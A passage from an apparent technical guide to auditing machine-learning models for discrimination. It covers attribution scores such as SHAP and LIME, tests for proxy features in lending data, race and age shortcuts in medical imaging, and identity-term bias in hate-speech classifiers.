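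The 0.12 is a gap in average probabilities. To divide a gap in approval rates among the features, the auditor has to compute the scores for the decision itself (1 for a loan, 0 for a refusal). Groups with equal average probabilities can have different approval rates. Suppose a model with one feature gives every woman a probability of 0.5, half of the men 0.2 and the other half 0.8. Both groups average 0.5, so the feature contributes nothing to the gap in averages, but a threshold of 0.6 approves half of the men and none of the women.

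Parts can also be non-zero when there is no gap. The earlier rule, which approves full-time workers with no missed payment, gives loans to 40 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men. Yet the marginal scores for all applicants give a part of +0.06 for working hours and −0.06 for missed payments. For these two reasons, *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) is right that splitting a gap in this way is neither sufficient nor necessary to prove demographic parity, which can be checked directly by counting decisions.

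### Why the parts are not causes

In the rule just described, missed payments have a part of −0.06 even though 40 women and 40 men have missed one. A missed payment scores −0.5 for a full-time worker, who is refused the loan because of it, but only −0.2 for a part-time worker, who would have been refused anyway. Thirty of the men who missed a payment work full-time, but only ten of the women do, so the men's average score is lower. The part depends on how missed payments combine with full-time or part-time work. Making women's and men's payment records more alike couldn't remove it, because the totals are already equal.

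Attributions also can't be used to predict what will happen if an engineer removes a feature and retrains the model. Begley and colleagues trained a neural network on the Adult dataset, then trained it further with a penalty for any change in output when the sex column changed. The attribution to sex fell to zero, but the gap between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, and the attributions to marital status and relationship grew. The two versions of the model gave the same prediction for more than 98% of people.

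They conclude that someone can hide unfairness in an individual part but not in the sum. This is true, but the sum is the gap itself, which anyone can calculate without Shapley values.

A feature's contribution to the gap between groups doesn't show whether the groups really differ or the records are wrong. The SHAP developers' guide *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* simulates 10,000 borrowers whose true risk doesn't depend on sex. When the simulation understates women's income, the model rates women as riskier, and reported income accounts for the gap. If women really did earn less, the chart would look the same, but the right response would be different because correcting the records wouldn't fix the problem.

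The fault may even lie in the training labels. In another simulation, the records omit some of women's defaults. This has no visible effect until the model also receives a feature correlated with sex, the customer's purchase score at a fictional shop. The model then uses this score to reproduce the error in the labels, and the score accounts for the gap even though it contains no measurement error.

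To separate faulty labels from faulty features, the guide suggests training another model with sex as an input. In the simulation, the part attributed to the purchase score moved to sex, while the part attributed to job history, which the simulation had understated for women, did not move. This worked because the simulated men and women had the same true risk. In real data, the part that moved to sex could equally reflect a real difference in repayment that the other columns don't capture.

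The split is still useful for finding problems that offset each other. When SHAP's guide combined the missing defaults with the understated job histories, it found no measurable gap overall, but both parts were clearly visible. Women who had never used the shop were still rated as riskier than they were.

*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) adds a statistical test of whether a feature's average score differs between groups by more than chance. On the same census data, the authors found that age, working hours and marital status drive the gap between women and men. They also recommend looking at each feature's average score in both groups, as well as the difference. If income raises approvals for both groups but more for men, giving it less weight narrows the gap by lowering approvals for everyone. If marital status helps men and hurts women, giving it less weight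 raises approvals for women. Comparing the averages is a sensible way to choose which feature to weaken first, but the retraining experiment on Adult shows that other features may take over its role.

### Comparing LIME, SHAP and the gap on census data

Papanikou and colleagues compared attribution scores with selection-rate gaps on three US census datasets: Adult, from 1994, and 2023 data from California and from Louisiana. On each, they trained a random forest to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, the favourable outcome. They then retrained it once without the sex column and once without the race column.

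The table gives the gap between men and women, or between white and Black people, before and after removing the protected attribute from the inputs. The LIME and SHAP columns give the difference between the two groups' average scores for that attribute. A positive number means the attribute favours men or white people.

| Attribute and data | Gap | LIME | SHAP | Gap without the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
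| Sex, Adult | 0.165 | 0.132 | 0.014 | 0.152 |
| Sex, California | 0.108 | 0.116 | 0.076 | 0.064 |
| Sex, Louisiana | 0.256 | 0.216 | 0.194 | 0.129 |
| Race, Adult | 0.099 | 0.002 | −0.092 | 0.102 |
| Race, California | 0.137 | 0.030 | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Race, Louisiana | 0.261 | 0.095 | 0.085 | 0.155 |

On the Louisiana data, LIME and SHAP both indicate that the model favours men and white people. On Adult, an auditor's conclusion would depend on the method. LIME suggests that sex has a large effect, about nine times SHAP's figure. For race, LIME shows almost no effect, while SHAP shows one in favour of Black people, even though the model predicts high incomes more often for white people.

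The gap can't show which method is right, because it includes the effect of proxies. Removing sex from the Adult model narrowed the gap by 0.013 (last column), close to SHAP's 0.014, but the new model could compensate by relying more on marital status and relationship, whose SHAP scores did rise. The original model may therefore have relied heavily on sex, as LIME suggests. Changing only the sex column in the original model's inputs and counting how many predictions flipped would have shown how much it relied on sex.

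The scores and the gaps also cover different people. For this comparison, the researchers computed scores only for people with a favourable prediction, which leaves out any woman who got an unfavourable one because of her sex. They used only 100 people per group (50 in Louisiana), so small differences may be due to chance.

A third method, DiCE, searches for a set of changes to a person's features that would reverse an unfavourable prediction. On Adult, these sets included a change of sex 43 percentage points more often for women than for men, and a change of race 66 points more often for Black people than for white people. The gaps were smaller in Louisiana (16 and 62 points), where LIME and SHAP found the strongest effects. DiCE can change several features at once, so its results don't show what changing sex or race alone would do.

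The researchers conclude that unequal selection rates usually come with unequal scores for the protected attribute, and they found similar patterns on COMPAS and with a second type of model. They also consider the methods trustworthy to some extent, because replacing the highest-ranked features with average values changed predictions more than replacing random ones. That test supports the rankings as a whole, but it is weak evidence about the scores for sex or race, on which the methods disagreed.

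Removing the column narrowed the gaps in California and Louisiana. The sex gap fell by roughly 40% in California and by half in Louisiana, and no model lost more than about three percentage points of accuracy. But every gap remained, and the race gap on Adult grew slightly.

### How the coding of a column changes its score

Recoding a column can change its SHAP score even when the model stays the same, as the earlier example of age ranges showed. Hwang and colleagues also retrained the model, using census data from Virginia. They grouped ages into different numbers of ranges and trained a new income model on each grouping. With fewer ranges, the average SHAP score for age was lower and age was less often the most important feature. Among people for whom exact age had ranked first, age often fell by three to five places. In some cases its rank changed by as many as 20 places.

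SHAP may have been right, because a model that receives only "under 50" can't distinguish a 25-year-old from a 45-year-old and so may rely less on age. But two lenders' scores for age aren't comparable if one uses exact ages and the other uses ranges. The effect also varied between age groups, so an average over all applicants can miss a large change for some of them.

The researchers then recoded race as one group against everyone else. The average score for race fell whichever group they singled out. With white people singled out, it fell only slightly, but race was the most important feature for far fewer people. With Asian people singled out, it fell sharply, but among the few people for whom race still ranked first, its average score was higher than before, so an auditor who looked only at the overall average would have missed these people.

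Software often splits race into several yes/no columns, such as "white" and "Black". Hwang and colleagues add up the scores of these columns to get the total for race, because each column alone shows only part of the effect. Likewise, an auditor running the flip test has to change both columns to record a Black applicant as white. Changing only one would give the model an applicant who belongs to both groups or to neither.

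If the model receives age as a range, the test also depends on where the boundaries fall. With a range of 40 to 49, changing an applicant's age from 41 to 49 can't affect the output, but changing it from 49 to 50 can. The auditor should choose ages that fit the suspicion being tested, for example by recording every applicant as 35 and then as 60, and check that the two ages fall in different ranges.

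## Testing for proxies when the protected attribute is left out

Lenders usually leave sex and race out of their models, so an auditor can't edit those inputs or compute attribution scores for them. Decisions can still differ between groups because other columns act as proxies. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose model never receives applicants' skin colour but learns that people in one postcode often default. If most people there belong to one ethnic group, the model will refuse that group more often. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that a combination of features, such as a browsing history, can also reveal a person's gender.

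When a model leaves out the protected attribute, attribution scores alone can't show whether another input acts as a proxy for it. Suppose a lender uses the same model in two cities, and in both, SHAP gives ZIP code 1 a score of +0.10 and ZIP code 2 a score of −0.10. In the first city, ZIP code 1 is 90% white and ZIP code 2 is 10% white. In the second, both are half white. The scores are identical, but the model's use of ZIP code favours white applicants only in the first city. The model and its inputs don't include the racial makeup of each ZIP code, so the auditor needs group labels from another source, at least for a sample of applicants.

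### Revealing the group and using that information

In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) say that a model uses a proxy when some part of its calculation is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also influences the output. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) calls the first condition capacity and the second use. He warns that there are so many ways to measure capacity that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and accuse many features of being proxies.

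The table below adapts an example from Datta and colleagues. Four ZIP codes have 100 applicants each. W1 and W2 each have 90 white and 10 Black applicants, while B1 and B2 each have 10 white and 90 Black applicants. W1 and B1 are suburbs. In each ZIP code, half of each racial group has savings and half is keen to borrow, and the two traits are independent.

| Rule | Who gets an offer | White / Black applicants with an offer | ZIP code reveals race | Rule uses ZIP code | Rule separates white areas from Black ones |
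|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | Everyone with savings | 100 / 100 | Yes | No | No |
| Suburb | W1 and B1 | 100 / 100 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Area | W1 and W2 | 180 / 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Masked | Keen applicants in W1 and W2, reluctant ones in B1 and B2 | 100 / 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the savings rule, an auditor who checked only capacity would object to the ZIP code column, which the rule ignores, and one who checked only use would object to savings, which reveal nothing about race here. Checking both can still mislead an auditor who treats the column as a whole. The suburb rule uses ZIP codes, which reveal race, but only to separate suburbs from the rest, and half of the suburban applicants are white. The masked rule makes equal numbers of offers to both groups, but most of its offers to Black applicants go to people who probably won't accept.

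Datta and colleagues therefore break the model's calculation into intermediate steps and check both conditions for each step. They measure association by normalised mutual information, on a scale from 0 to 1, and influence by how often the decision changes when they replace the step's result with that of another random person. Under the area and masked rules, the step "is this W1 or W2?" has an association with race of 0.36 and an influence of 0.5. Under the suburb rule, the step "is this a suburb?" has an association of 0. The method needs the model's code, and it can miss cases where many weak proxies together have a large influence.

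An auditor who can see only the model's outputs can change the suspected proxy and rerun the model, as *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) suggests. Moving an applicant from W1 to B2 changes the decision under both the suburb rule and the area rule, so this change can't distinguish the two rules. Moving the applicant from W1 to B1, another suburb, changes the decision only under the area rule. The two ZIP codes should therefore differ in racial make-up and in as little else as possible.

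This test measures how the model responds to an edited form, which may differ from the form the applicant would have submitted if their life had gone differently. Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring model that gives a lot of weight to years of programming and almost none to degree subject. Editing the subject hardly changes the score, but someone who had studied computer science would probably also have programmed for longer. Some definitions of proxy discrimination count this indirect effect, so the auditor should report whether the test covers it.

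### How much a feature reveals

The simplest measures of capacity average over everyone, so they can hide a value that strongly predicts the protected attribute. Weerts and colleagues measured the mutual information between sex and the relationship column in the Adult census data and got only 0.271, on a scale where 1 means that either column determines the other. But all but one of the 19,716 people listed as "husband" were men, and all but three of the 2,331 listed as "wife" were women. The average is low because the other categories, such as "own child", reveal much less about sex.

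Sharma proposes testing the most revealing part of a feature instead. The test flags a feature if, in some region of its values (one category, or one band of a number), the share of group members reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of all applicants. B is the required strength of evidence, meaning how many times more common the value has to be among group members than among everyone else. The formula is Bayes' rule. Before anyone looks at the feature, the odds that an applicant belongs to the group are π / (1 − π), and evidence of strength B multiplies those odds by B.

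With B = 19 and a group that makes up half of all applicants, the odds rise from 1 to 19, so T = 19/20 = 0.95. For a group that makes up 3%, they rise from 0.031 to 0.588, so T = 0.588/1.588, or about 0.37. A fixed threshold of 0.95 would require evidence of strength B = 614 for the smaller group, so hardly any feature would count as a proxy for it.

In one of Sharma's simulations, the group made up 20% of the population but 91% of the people in one narrow band of a feature. The feature's correlation with group membership was 0.02 and its AUROC was 0.52, so by both measures it seemed to reveal almost nothing about membership. Sharma's test estimated the group's highest share in any band at 0.86, above the threshold of 0.83. The result depends on the width of the bands, since no feature could look like a proxy if one band covered everyone, and every feature would look like a perfect proxy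 if each band held one person.

Applied to the Adult data with B = 19, the test gives results such as these:

| Value | Group tested | Group's share of everyone | Threshold | Group's share of people with this value | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wife | Women | 33% | 0.90 | 0.999 | Yes |
| Married to a civilian | Men | 67% | 0.98 | 0.89 | No |
| Born in Japan | Asian or Pacific Islander | 3.1% | 0.38 | 0.58 | Yes |
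| Born in the Dominican Republic | Other race | 0.8% | 0.14 | 0.20 | Yes |

A flag doesn't mean the value identifies anyone's group. In the last row, four fifths of the people born in the Dominican Republic were not in the "other race" category, although that birthplace is still much more common in the category than outside it. A more serious limit is that a weak proxy can pass the test and still matter more than a strong one, because it covers many more people. In the second row, being married to a civilian provides evidence of strength only 3.8, so it passes, but it applies to nearly half the people (22,379 of 48,842), and marital status is one of the main sources of the gap between men and women in this dataset.

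The method does not determine B. Sharma suggests using features that reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores, as reference points, but any feature less revealing than those would then pass automatically. Sharma also reports that lending institutions often sort variables into green, yellow and red lists, and that regulators give them no concrete metrics for doing so. The source for this is *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a study that draws on 35 interviews.

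Sharma works for Upstart, a US consumer lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. These ties don't affect the arithmetic, but a lender that chooses B after seeing the results can clear any feature it wants to keep. The auditor should fix B in advance and also report which features other values of B would have flagged.

### Features that reveal the group only together

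Sharma's test examines one feature at a time, so it misses features that reveal the protected attribute only in combination. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a boys' school that began to admit girls. Suppose its first female graduates left 20 years ago, 60% of all its graduates are men, and half of all applicants who left school more than 20 years ago are men. Neither the school nor the leaving date alone reveals much about an applicant's sex, but every applicant who left this school more than 20 years ago is a man.

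To find combinations of features that act as a proxy, Weerts and colleagues suggest training a classifier to predict the group from a set of features. The classifier should be the same type of model as the one under audit, because a linear classifier could miss a combination that the lender's neural network uses.

As with slices of errors, some combinations of columns will look revealing only by chance, so the auditor should confirm each finding on new data. Datta and colleagues point out that, given enough columns, one can expect to predict almost any protected attribute from all of them together. A successful prediction from the full set is therefore little evidence about the model, and the auditor still has to find out whether the model uses this information.

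### Group labels estimated from surname and address

All these tests require data on who belongs to which group. Lenders often don't have this data, and in the US they commonly use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses an applicant's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to a racial group.

Using estimates of group membership makes the bands look more alike than they are. Suppose the estimates average 0.9 for group members and 0.1 for everyone else. In a band where 95% of people are members, the estimated share is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. If the group makes up half of all applicants and B = 19, the threshold is 0.95, so the test misses a feature that should just fail. Sharma's remedy is to lower the threshold to 0.86. This requires a sample with known labels to measure the two averages, and it assumes that those averages are the same in every band.

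Measured gaps in selection rates shrink too. If the lender approves 60% of one group and 40% of another group of equal size, weighting each decision by these estimates gives 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58% and 42%, so the gap appears to be 16 points instead of 20. This calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to approval within each group. If the estimates are worst for people in mixed neighbourhoods, who may also have different approval rates, the measured gap could be too large or too small. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) cautions that results from substitute labels can differ from those for the true groups.

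Race labels estimated using addresses can't be used to test whether ZIP codes are a proxy for race. ZIP codes will appear to reveal race partly because the address was used to estimate it. The auditor needs self-reported race for this test, at least from a sample.

### Predicting the group from the attribution scores

*Beyond Demographic Parity*, by Mougan and colleagues, describes a test that covers all of a model's features at once:

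1. Compute SHAP scores for applicants whose group the auditor knows. If the model has a protected column, leave out its score.
2. Use some of these applicants to train a second classifier that predicts the group from the scores.
3. Measure the classifier's AUROC on the remaining applicants, and test whether it exceeds 0.5 by more than chance would explain.

Mougan and colleagues say that a model achieves "equal treatment" if its attribution scores carry no information about the group. No classifier can then predict the group from the scores with an AUC above 0.5. If a second classifier trained to do this does exceed 0.5, its weights show which features' scores help predict the group.

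Attribution scores are more informative than the inputs because a feature that the model ignores scores zero for everyone. This holds for marginal SHAP but not for conditional SHAP, so the auditor should use the marginal version. In one simulation, a feature was associated with the group but irrelevant to the outcome. A classifier trained to predict the group from the inputs raised a false alarm, while one trained on the scores stayed near 0.5, which is chance level.

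The scores can also show differences that don't appear in the outputs. The earlier rule that approves full-time workers with no missed payment gives loans to equal numbers of women and men, so the decision doesn't help predict an applicant's sex. But a full-time worker with a missed payment scores +0.1 for hours and −0.5 for payments, and 30 of the 40 applicants with these scores are men. The best possible classifier for predicting sex from the scores would reach an AUROC of 0.66.

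Running the test on the inputs, the scores and the outputs separates three situations:

| Model | AUROC from inputs | AUROC from scores | AUROC from outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the revealing features | Above 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uses them, but the effects cancel | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uses them and produces a gap | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 |

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further, claiming that a classifier beating chance proves the model treats groups differently. This is too strong if "treats differently" means applying different rules. A lender that looks only at income applies the same rule to everyone, but if men earn more on average, their income scores will be higher and the model will fail the test. Given enough data, almost any useful model would fail for some group. On US census data, Mougan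 and colleagues found that education contributed strongly to the differences between racial groups' scores, and they call it a highly discriminatory proxy. But education also helps predict income, which was the model's task. A failed test therefore identifies features to examine, but the auditor still has to establish why the model uses them.

### Removing a column can shift its influence to others

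A feature may have become influential only because the developers removed the protected attribute. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, explain this with a model that learns interest rates from past decisions. In a numerical version of their example, loan clerks charged applicants with an average salary 7% if they were white and 9% if they weren't, regardless of neighbourhood. Half of the applicants were white. 80% of the white applicants and 20% of the others lived in wealthier areas, so the correlation between race and area was 0.6.

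A linear model trained with the race column learns the clerks' rule and gives area a weight of zero. If the developers drop race, the best fit is 8%, minus 0.6 points for a wealthier area or plus 0.6 for a poorer one. The weight on area is the correlation between race and area (0.6) multiplied by race's original effect of one point in either direction.

| Applicant | Past decisions | Model without race | Race averaged out |
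|---|---|---|---|
| White, wealthier area | 7% | 7.4% | 8% |
| White, poorer area | 7% | 8.6% | 8% |
| Not white, wealthier area | 9% | 7.4% | 8% |
| Not white, poorer area | 9% | 8.6% | 8% |

Dropping race reduces the average gap between the groups from 2 points to 0.72. The remaining gap comes through area, and white people in poorer areas pay more because of past discrimination against others. The same mechanism may help explain why gaps remained in the census models after researchers removed the sex or race column.

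The last column shows the repair that Grabowicz and colleagues propose. The developers train the model with race included, so that the weight on race captures the effect of discrimination in the past decisions. For each new applicant, they then average the model's outputs over the possible values of race, weighted by each group's share of the population. Area keeps its weight of zero, and the developers don't need to know the new applicant's race. In simulations, this method kept the influence of the other features close to what it was in the full model and left a smaller gap between groups than dropping the race column did.

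The repair requires race labels for training. If those labels are estimates, the model will probably attribute only part of the past discrimination to the race column and some of the rest to area. The other columns may also reflect discrimination. If discrimination has lowered some applicants' salaries, Grabowicz and colleagues would correct the salary figures first and then apply the same procedure to the interest rate.

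An auditor with the training data can use the same idea to find substitutes. The auditor trains the model several times with the protected column and several times without it, because scores vary between training runs, and looks for features whose scores consistently grow when the column is missing. Tschantz distinguishes these substitutes from features that the model would have used anyway. In the example, the model uses area only as a substitute for race, but it would use salary even if race were included.

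### Proxies that are also relevant

Length of credit history, an earlier example of a proxy, may also help to predict repayment. Under a Federal Reserve definition that Sharma cites, a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its association with the group. An auditor can check this by comparing outcomes within each group.

Suppose borrowers under 30 default on 10% of loans and older borrowers on 5%, regardless of how long their credit histories are. If 80% of people with short histories are under 30, compared with 20% of those with long ones, the default rates are 9% for short histories and 6% for long ones. History length predicts default overall but adds nothing once the lender knows the borrower's age, so it is a proxy under this definition. If people with short histories defaulted more often within each age group, history length would not be a proxy, however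 strongly it revealed age. Sharma objects that the definition ignores how much a feature reveals about the protected attribute and depends on the outcome that the model predicts. The two approaches measure different things, and a feature can both reveal the protected attribute and help predict the outcome beyond what that attribute predicts.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* quotes the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who argue that withholding such features often removes information with "demonstrable and justifiable relevance". Sharma adjusts the feature as a compromise between keeping and removing it. In Californian census data, people without a high-school diploma were disproportionately in the category "some other race". Adjusting the education column lowered that category's highest estimated share of any band from 29% to 16%, and kept 77%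 of the improvement in AUROC that education provided.

A flexible enough model could undo this adjustment, because the software calculates each person's adjustment from the other columns, which the model also receives. The model could then recover the original education level exactly. All the columns together therefore contain as much information about race as before, even though the adjusted feature contains less on its own. The auditor should test the columns of the adjusted data together as well as one at a time.

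A lender still has to decide whether to use credit history, even if it can measure the effects perfectly. Suppose removing credit history would raise the default rate from 5.0% to 5.4% and narrow the approval gap between older and younger applicants from 12 points to 7. The lender has to judge whether the narrower gap is worth the extra defaults, within whatever limits the law sets. Datta and colleagues leave this decision to human experts and use their software only to find the proxies. Predictive accuracy can't replace that judgement, because a business could claim that it needs any feature that improves its predictions, as Grabowicz and colleagues observe. In their interest-rate example, that would include the applicant's neighbourhood, which improves the predictions only because it helps to reproduce the clerks' discrimination.

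## Testing reliance on protected attributes in images and text

An auditor of a loan model can edit the sex column, but an image has no such column. Each pixel records only a colour or brightness, so race or sex can appear only as a pattern across many pixels. A saliency map shows where those pixels are, and a person has to work out what they mean. If the map highlights a patient's collarbones, the model may be responding to age, bone density, posture or the scanner's settings. Text is a little easier, because words such as "she" and "Muslim" refer to a group directly. But a CV can also reveal that an applicant is a woman by mentioning a women's college or a netball trophy, and no word list covers every such clue.

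### Recognising race from X-rays

Race in X-rays is the best-known case of an attribute that saliency maps failed to locate. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally believe to be almost impossible. The networks' AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays (including tests on other hospitals' images), 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

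The researchers couldn't find a simple explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached no more than 0.65. They also degraded the chest X-rays in various ways:

| Change to the images | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Resolution of 160 by 160 pixels | Above 0.95 |
| Resolution of 4 by 4 pixels | Still above chance |
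| Brightest areas (mostly bone) clipped | 0.95 and 0.96 for Black patients in two datasets |
| Noise added | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Regions highlighted by saliency maps covered | 0.67 or higher |

Networks trained on X-rays filtered to keep only fine detail still predicted race well, even though the radiologists on the team couldn't recognise the filtered images as X-rays.

Saliency maps didn't reveal any region that consistently mattered. The researchers also divided the X-rays into a grid of nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, and one square alone was usually almost as good as the whole image. Occlusion therefore gives each square a score near zero. This is the same problem of backup cues as before, with up to nine cues instead of two.

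It is still unclear what the networks use to predict race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately and did poorly at other institutions. The paper suggests that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because heart ultrasound may contain less information about race than a chest X-ray does. But Gichoya and colleagues could only rule out the explanations they had data on.

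A human reviewer is unlikely to spot all the demographic signals a model can detect in an image. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a model with three experienced radiologists on 480 chest X-rays and found that the model identified patients' demographics better than the radiologists did.

### Encoding an attribute and using it

The researchers trained those networks to recognise race, so the results don't show that a network trained for diagnosis uses race. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the study, came closer to testing this. The team used the test described earlier, training a new final layer on a frozen disease-detection network to predict race, and its predictions reached an AUROC of 0.86.

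Glocker and colleagues ran the same kind of test with controls. On one dataset, the AUROC for predicting race was 0.78 to 0.80 with a disease-detection network, 0.77 to 0.79 with a network trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 to 0.75 with random weights. Neither control network was trained on X-rays, so neither can have learned to use race in diagnosis. The test therefore mostly shows how easily a new layer can extract race from any detailed description of the image.

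*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* finds demographic information in models for X-rays, eye images and skin images, and argues that encoding it leads to performance gaps between groups. Testing this argument requires changing how strongly a model encodes this information and checking whether the gap changes.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, did exactly that. They gave a disease-detection network a second final layer that predicts age, and multiplied the training updates from this layer by a factor. A positive factor makes the shared inner layers carry more information about age, and a negative one makes them carry less. Using 25 factors and five runs of each, they trained 125 networks per experiment. They then checked whether the networks that encoded age more strongly were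 also less fair, meaning that their error rates varied more with the patient's age. A similar experiment tested race. In this table, a positive correlation points to a shortcut:

| Diagnosis and attribute | Training data | Correlation between encoding and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, age | Original | 0.22 |
| Fluid around the lungs, age | Sick patients 11 years older on average | 0.67 |
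| Fluid around the lungs, age | Ages balanced | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Enlarged heart, race | Original | 0.47 |
| Acne, age | Original | 0.18 (not significant) |

How accurately a network estimated age was a poor indicator of its fairness. Among networks whose age estimates were off by about nine years on average, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data, and by 47% per decade after training on the data with the 11-year gap.

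Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut doesn't appear to explain the acne model's unfairness. The evidence is thin, since the model's result of 0.18 (p = 0.07) is close to the 0.22 (p = 0.02) that they count as a shortcut. The method also needs the training data and more than a hundred rounds of training, so it suits developers better than outside auditors.

Someone with access only to a finished model's inner layers can erase the attribute and retrain the disease classifier, as Kim and colleagues did. If performance drops, it could mean that the classifier was using a shortcut, treating old-looking eyes as diseased because glaucoma is more common in old age. It could also mean that glaucoma and ageing change the eye in similar ways, so that erasing age also erased real signs of disease.

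In *Shortcut or Overlap*, Ritvij Sharma (2026) distinguishes shortcuts from shared biology by pairing each sick patient with a healthy one of the same sex and within two years of the same age. Within the pairs, age and sex no longer help to predict the diagnosis, so erasing a shortcut should not reduce performance, while erasing shared biology still should. Because removing any information can reduce performance somewhat, the test subtracts the loss caused by erasing randomly reassigned ages and sexes.

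On one set of eye photographs, erasing age and sex lowered the AUROC for glaucoma by 0.032 to 0.090, depending on the model. The loss disappeared in 79 pairs matched on age. On a larger set, erasing age and sex still lowered one model's AUROC by 0.008 after matching on age alone, but had no measurable effect after matching on sex as well. An auditor who had matched only on age would therefore have mistaken a shortcut based on sex for a biological signal.

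The paper finds no loss above the matched test's resolution of 0.005 in any of its 12 combinations of model and diagnosis, and concludes that shortcuts best explain all 12. This is convincing for the larger losses among all patients. But in a trial with a planted biological overlap, erasure caused a loss of 0.125 among all patients and only 0.007 in the matched test, so the test could easily miss a smaller overlap. The study also covers only age and sex, not race.

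An auditor with only the model's outputs can check whether the disease score rises with age among healthy patients. In one of Ritvij Sharma's models, the correlation between score and age in this group was 0.26 before further training on the smaller glaucoma dataset and 0.47 to 0.50 afterwards. The AUROC stayed at about 0.83, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

None of these tests fully explains why a model performs worse for some groups. When Kim and colleagues erased race, the average performance gap between racial groups fell only from 0.071 to 0.070. When they instead erased heart failure and an irregular heartbeat, the gap widened to 0.079. Glocker and colleagues resampled their test data so that racial groups had similar ages and disease rates. Some differences disappeared, but on one dataset the model still detected fluid around the lungs in 72% of affected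 Black patients and 78% of affected white patients.

### Concept scores and edited photographs

In photographs of people, an auditor can often name a visible cue, such as a necktie, and score that concept instead of individual pixels. TCAV, the concept-based method from the earlier user study, does this as follows:

1. Collect pictures with neckties and similar pictures without them.
2. Run them through the model and record the values h at one inner layer.
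3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of values. The direction v at right angles to its boundary points towards "necktie".
4. For each photograph in the class under audit, compute sensitivity = ∇f(h) · v, where f is the class score as a function of the inner-layer values.
5. Report the share of photographs with a positive sensitivity.

For example, if the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so a small move towards "necktie" would raise the score. The auditor should repeat the calculation with directions learned from random sets of pictures, because even a meaningless direction can give a share near 0 or 1 if the gradients for a class are all similar.

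The result depends on what the example pictures have in common. If most of the necktie pictures show men in offices, v will point partly towards men and partly towards offices.

In CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, wearing a necktie correlates strongly with being male, so a model could use neckties as a proxy for sex. In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues trained a network to recognise smiles in photographs selected so that neckties predicted smiling. They measured the share of LRP scores that fell in a box around the necktie area. Methods that suppress the necktie direction in an inner layer tended to lower this share, and they narrowed the difference in error rates between people with and without neckties.

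The researchers see this as evidence that moving attribution away from a protected attribute and improving fairness go together. Their results include an exception, since adjusting only the decision threshold changes who gets which label but doesn't change the maps. They also treated the necktie itself as the protected attribute, and didn't test whether the repaired network still uses beards or hair length to infer sex.

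To test whether a model relies on sex or race itself, the auditor needs two images of the same person that differ only in that attribute, so software has to generate the second one. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2025) does this for chest X-rays. Its image generator converts an X-ray into a numerical code, removes information about the patient's race or sex from the code, and redraws the X-ray with a different value for that attribute. A statistical test then compares the diagnostic model's outputs for the two versions.

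On artificial data, the method detected 96.1% of biased models but wrongly flagged 22.0% of fair ones. At those rates, if 10 of 100 models were biased, it would correctly flag about 10 and wrongly flag about 20. On two collections of real X-rays, it detected about 96% of strongly biased models and flagged about 15% of the least biased ones. A positive result is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it is not enough to conclude that a model is biased.

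An edit can also change more than the auditor intended. The method assumes that everything else in the image is independent of the protected attribute, which is often untrue of real patients. Suppose enlarged hearts are more common among the Black patients in the data. A code with no information about race can't fully record heart size, so the generator has to rely partly on the race label to reconstruct it. Changing the label would then change heart size too, and a good diagnostic model should respond to that change.

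The auditor can measure heart size before and after the edit, and ask radiologists whether the signs of disease are the same in both versions. The auditor can also regenerate each X-ray with its original label to see how much the software changes the image even when the label stays the same.

### Identity terms in hate-speech classifiers

Classifiers that detect hate speech can learn to treat words such as "Muslim" or "gay" as evidence of hate, because these words are common in abusive posts. They may then flag harmless comments by or about the groups these words name. Attribution for text is easier to interpret than saliency maps for images, because the auditor can look up the score of a word whose meaning is clear.

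*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) used such scores to find the problem and to correct it. Its attribution method, sampling and occlusion, removes a word and records the change in the hate score, averaged over different versions of the surrounding text. During training, the researchers added a penalty for high scores on a list of identity terms:

total loss = classification loss + α × Σ (score of identity term)²

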